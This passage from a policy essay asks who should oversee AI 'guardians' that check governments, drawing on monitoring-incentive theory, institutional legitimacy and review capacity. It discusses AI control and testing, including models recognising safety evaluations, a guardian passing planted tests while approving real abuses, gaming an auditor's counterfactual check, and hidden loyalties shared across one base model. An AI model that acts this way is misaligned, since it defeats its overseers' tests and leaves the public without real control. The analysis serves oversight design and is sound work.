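- Some people, whom he called "intervenors", won't act corruptly and have enough power or standing to restrain others.

Voters could discipline the governors only while elections stay free, as Hurwicz acknowledged, and free elections are among the things the guardians are supposed to protect. A circle of guards, each watching the next, works only if the watching keeps each guard honest, which Hurwicz assumed. Five guardians that monitor one another would form such a circle, but a defect in a shared base model could make several of them miss the same thing.

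Hurwicz conceded that intervenors may be rare among people. A developer could try to make one by training a guardian to refuse corrupt requests even when nobody is looking, but everyone else would then have to trust the developer.

### Testing the monitor in secret

A monitor may also be lazy. *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2012) shows how to make monitors do their job even when checking takes effort and nobody else can see what they see. The working paper (Rahman, 2010) begins with Ann, who owns a restaurant and pays Bob to compare the till with the night's bills. If she pays him a bonus for finding a mismatch, he can report one without looking. If she pays him the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to look.

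Rahman's solution is for Ann to take money from the till herself on some nights, in secret, and to pay Bob only if his report matches what she did. Suppose she does this with probability p, and measure Bob's pay in units of the effort it takes him to check. A version of Rahman's contract pays him

1/p for reporting a shortfall she caused, and 1/(1 − p) for correctly reporting none

If p is 10% and Bob's effort is worth $1, these payments are $10 and about $1.11. Bob earns an average of $2 a night by checking, or $1 after subtracting his effort. He would also average $1 by guessing, so a slightly higher reward makes checking the better choice. If Ann takes money on only one night in a hundred, the reward for spotting it has to rise to $100.

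Security agencies already test airport screeners by projecting images of bombs onto their X-ray screens. A testing body could likewise add forged requests to a guardian's queue, such as one to dismiss the electoral commission. It could also test the governors by inserting mistakes into the decisions that reach them and checking whether they notice.

The contract works only if the tester keeps its promises, the tests stay secret, the rewards are large enough and nobody leaks the answers. Human governors could plausibly work under such a contract. An AI guardian has no use for $100, but its operator could instead keep the versions that pass and retire those that fail. Secrecy would be harder, because a model may recognise a test. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) cites research in which leading models detected safety evaluations with up to about 80% accuracy. A guardian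 that recognised the forged request could refuse it and still approve a real one.

Ann also wants the truth because she loses money if the till is short. The public has a similar interest in an honest guardian but can't plant the tests itself, so it has to trust the testing body. That body at least has a narrow job, and it could publish each test after using it.

### When the monitor can make a deal

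Neither Hurwicz's circle nor Rahman's contract copes well with collusion. Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, studies a chain in which each monitor may investigate the one before, and may take a bribe to keep quiet. Monitor n will expose monitor n − 1 only if

Rₙ ≥ Pₙ₋₁ + αPₙ

where Rₙ is the reward for exposing the wrongdoer, Pₙ₋₁ is the wrongdoer's punishment, α is the chance that the next monitor will falsely accuse monitor n, and Pₙ is the punishment for that. If the reward is smaller, both are better off if the wrongdoer pays for silence.

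But a large reward also tempts monitors to invent accusations. To deter that, the next monitor must be able to trigger a larger punishment, and must then receive a larger reward for doing so honestly. Suppose an investigation costs a tenth of the largest reward society can afford and uncovers wrongdoing half the time. Strulovici's formula then requires rewards to grow by at least 5% at each level, so they would exceed the limit within about 45 levels. Real chains are much shorter, but they would still fail in the model if any link broke, because each monitor is honest only when the next one might investigate honestly. A single break therefore removes the incentive for honesty from every monitor before it.

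Strulovici's answer to Juvenal is therefore "no one", if monitors have no ethical motives, neighbours can collude, and rewards and punishments are limited. He adds that having several monitors at each level may make collusion harder, which gives some support for a panel, but that they would then have to agree on what they had found.

A trained guardian might not fit the theorem's assumption about motives, since a minister can't offer it money or a job. But its governors do fit the assumption, and they can change the guardian. Well-designed incentives can therefore reduce the number of people the public has to trust, but the public must still trust someone, and people disagree about who that should be.

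### Governors whom elected officials can dismiss

One view is that public power is legitimate only if elected officials can dismiss the people who exercise it. The Supreme Court's *Slaughter* ruling put a version of this view into American law. A guardian that halts a government's actions exercises public power. Voters can't dismiss its governors directly, so if elected officials can't either, an election may replace the whole government and leave an unpopular guardian in place.

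*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) reviews several philosophers who support part of this argument. David Estlund holds that knowing better than other people doesn't give anyone the right to rule them. Robert Dahl argued that no group had ever shown the knowledge and virtue that guardianship requires. Philip Pettit argues that even a kind ruler dominates people who have no effective control over what the ruler may do to them. Estlund's and Pettit's objections apply even to a guardian that makes excellent decisions. Dahl's may not, since Rost notes that a superintelligent system might have the knowledge Dahl thought no human could have.

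The elected official with the power to dismiss a governor may be the one who wants to get rid of the electoral commission. One safeguard would be to let parliament vote to dismiss a governor for any reason, but delay the dismissal until after the next general election. Voters would have the final say, and the old governors would still be in office if the majority tried to rig that election. However, an incompetent governor might stay for another four or five years unless there were separate grounds for removal.

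### Tucker's conditions

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, argues in *Unelected Power* (2018) that legislators may put a body beyond their day-to-day control if the task is suitable and they set its limits. The table paraphrases his conditions and applies them to a guardian.

| Condition | Would a guardian meet it? |
|---|---|
| Legislators can specify the goal | Only if it is narrow, such as "no dismissal of an election official without a court order" |
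| The public's preferences are fairly stable and concern a major social cost | Probably, for fair elections |
| Politicians can't credibly commit to the policy themselves | Yes, since a leader who needs restraint has a reason to lift it |
| The tools should work, and there are experts outside the body | Not yet, because nobody has run a guardian and the field is small |
| The body won't make big choices about values, distribution or political power | Doubtful |
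| Legislators can oversee both the body and the system it belongs to | Not without more technical staff |
| Public esteem helps bind officials to the task | Perhaps for the governors, but not for the AI system |

The condition on political power is the hardest to meet because a guardian rules on who may hold public authority. A guardian makes a large choice if it decides whether a flood justifies postponing an election, but not if it only checks whether a minister has the court order required by law. Tucker's conditions therefore favour a guardian that checks procedure and refers the larger judgements to a court or parliament. Such a guardian would do little about gradual disempowerment, which can proceed through lawful steps.

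Tucker also wants the body's powers and procedures set out in advance, along with what happens when a crisis pushes it to their limits. For instance, a guardian's charter could require that any case it doesn't cover go to the constitutional court within 48 hours, and bar the guardian from approving the action in the meantime.

### Many checks and no superior

The governors might answer to several bodies rather than a single superior. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes a "polycentric" arrangement, in which several partly independent centres watch one another and each can apply a different kind of pressure. AI companies can publish who has the authority to stop a system, legislatures can attach conditions to budgets, investors can withhold money and customers can refuse to buy.

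Courts could review whether a guardian's governors had followed the charter, auditors could inspect their spending, parliament could amend their mandate and journalists could expose their conflicts of interest. None of these bodies would be in charge of the others, so a captor could not control them all by capturing one, as it could by capturing the top of a hierarchy. Each body would need to notice only the kind of abuse it understands.

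But when everyone holds a partial check, each may wait for someone else to act. Even a single regulator with strong powers can hesitate. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that the Swiss financial regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest, before the bank collapsed in 2023. A charter could reduce the waiting by requiring those who hold checks to use them in set circumstances. For example, if any two governors reported interference, the audit office would have to open an inquiry within 30 days and publish its reasons for closing it.

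### Equipping the institutions that already exist

Forethought's policy agenda would put the effort into legislatures, courts, audit offices and civil society. Its proposals for the United States include:

- logging all government use of AI and treating the logs as federal records
- sending automatic warnings of suspicious AI behaviour to a congressional committee, or to a court like the one that approves secret surveillance
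- letting whistleblowers in national security talk to Congress
- giving the GAO more capacity to audit military and intelligence AI
- training lawmakers and judges to use AI, building tools for them, and reviving Congress's Office of Technology Assessment
- using freedom-of-information requests to find out what AI the government buys and how it uses it

This plan is appealing because voters, judges and legislators already have recognised authority, so nobody has to invent a new kind of governor. Much of it can also start now. Congress has to pass military and intelligence bills every year, and members can attach new rules to them. Watchdog groups can file requests without permission. Forethought also expects divided government to create demand for oversight, and the November 2026 elections have since given Democrats both chambers of Congress.

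Forethought argues that AI systems are in principle easier to audit than officials, because they reason in text and create records as they work. That advantage depends on the text continuing to reflect what the system is doing, and Korbak said OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor this. The warning system would itself be a small guardian that someone would have to choose and train. If Congress bought it from the company that supplied the executive's agents, the same hidden loyalty could affect both.

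Civil society may be weakest where the danger is greatest, because journalists can't request classified information. Forethought is unsure how much difference this part of the agenda would make. It also doesn't yet have a good answer for how legislatures and courts could work at machine speed while preserving democratic values. Still, most of these measures would be useful with or without guardians, and they would give a guardian's governors more capable institutions to answer to.

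### Governors who need AI to judge an AI

All four positions assume that someone can tell whether a guardian is doing its job. Legislators know less about money than central bankers do, but they can still judge a central bank by inflation, question it and replace its governor. Rost argues that one of these checks can fail while the others still work. For example, a bank may explain itself badly but still have to answer to a committee.

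He expects the checks to weaken together when an AI system is far more capable than its overseers. Publishing the system's reasoning doesn't help people who can't follow it, and a hearing doesn't help if they can't assess the answers. They could judge the system by its results, but it might be the only one able to tell whether they were measuring the right results. Rost distinguishes *opacity*, where better tools could reveal the reasoning, from *incomprehensibility*, where people can see the reasoning but can't follow it.

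Rost's argument concerns a single system well beyond any human in most fields. He considers whether such a system was bound to fail his tests, which come from democratic theory, and replies that the same tests give mixed results for existing institutions. A guardian that checked court orders would be a much milder case. Rost also thinks any workable arrangement would probably need several systems checking one another, which supports having a panel. But if the guardians disagreed about something nobody else understood, people would still have to choose between them.

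The governors would naturally ask another AI system for advice. Suppose a guardian gets 50 of 1,000 cases wrong. If the governors' adviser recognises 80% of the mistakes, it misses 10. If it shares the guardian's base model and recognises only 10%, it misses 45. The governors would follow the same procedures in both cases. Even if nobody could bribe or dismiss them, they might contribute almost nothing, and the country would have formally independent governors but no human control over the guardian.

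A regulator can order a shutdown without knowing how a system works, as Rost observes in his other paper, which rates six existing or proposed models of oversight. One of his tests is whether an overseer can correct or stop a system. The FDA does well on it because it can recall medical devices. The UK's AI Security Institute employs expert testers but fails the test because it can't block a model's release. These are one analyst's ratings, and he says that six cases can't show whether oversight is weak because the AI is so capable or because the institutions are badly designed.

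Shutting down a guardian is exactly what some captors want, however, so the governors need to know when they should do it.

### Finding out whether anyone can say no

Rosenbacke and colleagues define control to mean that identifiable people can detect a serious problem, challenge a decision and stop it in time, and can be held to account if they fail to act. They want AI developers, and anyone who funds, regulates or uses their systems, to say publicly who inside can say no, who outside checks the decision, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than people can check it. An acceptable answer includes a name, a date, a number that others can measure, and a stop that someone has used or tested. If nobody has used or tested one, the organisation should admit it.

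They propose three measures. Each consequential decision would have a named owner and a record, written beforehand, of who challenged it. An outside supervisor, paid from a pooled fund, would have the power to stop certain actions. Developers would publish how long they took to build a system and how long an independent team took to check it. The gap between the two matters mainly as a sign of "review debt", where the next system arrives before anyone has dealt with the open questions about the last.

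A team that needs a week to examine one of a guardian's decisions can examine about 50 a year. If the guardian makes 400 a year, the review debt grows by 350 decisions annually, and the governors must hire seven more teams, check only a sample or hand the checking to AI. People might keep up with the rare cases that need formal approval, but they would not keep up with the millions of smaller acts.

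Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review, and no trial has tested any of the measures for this purpose. A name on a record also doesn't show that the person named understood the decision. A testing body would do more by planting mistakes for the governors and their adviser to find. If they missed most of them, everyone would know that their approval meant little, and the charter could require the governors to stop relying on that adviser. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that "There is no last checker, only the next one", and the testing body needs a check too.

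### Four practical replies

*Published reasons* would let outsiders compare a guardian's decisions with its charter. A capable system may give a convincing reason that had nothing to do with its decision, so the reasons should be specific enough to test. If a guardian says it refused the minister because no court had ordered the dismissal, an auditor can add a court order to the file and run a copy of the guardian again. If the copy still refuses, the stated reason was incomplete or false. The auditor doesn't need to understand the model's internal workings to run this test, but a guardian that recognised it could comply just to make its stated reason look true.

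*Replaying past decisions* can detect tampering, and the governors could also use old cases to judge the guardian with hindsight. Three years after a transfer of command, they may know whether the emergency was real and whether the general gave the troops back, so they could see that the guardian was wrong without having to follow its reasoning. This method is too slow to stop a coup, and it works better for approvals than refusals, since nobody can observe what would have happened if a refused action had gone ahead.

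*Citizen panels*, drawn by lot for a few weeks, would have no careers to protect and little opportunity to make the long-term bargains that Tirole feared. They could read a sample of decisions and question the governors in public. They wouldn't need to understand neural networks to judge whether a dismissal should have gone ahead. Rost cites a study in which untrained volunteers predicted reoffending almost as well as a commercial tool used in American courts. But that tool was simple, and a panel judging a sophisticated guardian would depend on whoever wrote its briefing. Both supporters and critics of a decision should therefore brief the panel. The panel could have the power to force an audit or a parliamentary debate, but not to overturn the guardian's decisions.

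*Legislative renewal at fixed dates* would make elected politicians take responsibility for keeping the guardian. An expiry date works even if nobody can judge the system, just as Roman dictators had to leave office within six months however well they had done. But renewal requires judgement, and Rost warns that legislators may keep handing more tasks to a system because it performs well, approving each step democratically. Legislators should vote on each of its powers separately and hear why a human institution couldn't do the job.

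If a guardian's mandate lapses unless legislators vote to renew it, a government can end it by keeping the vote off the agenda, but if the mandate continues automatically, legislators may never review it. The charter could require a recorded vote a year after each general election and keep the mandate in force unless a majority voted to end it. A decision to end it, like the dismissal of a governor, would take effect only after the next election, so that voters could first replace the members who had made it.
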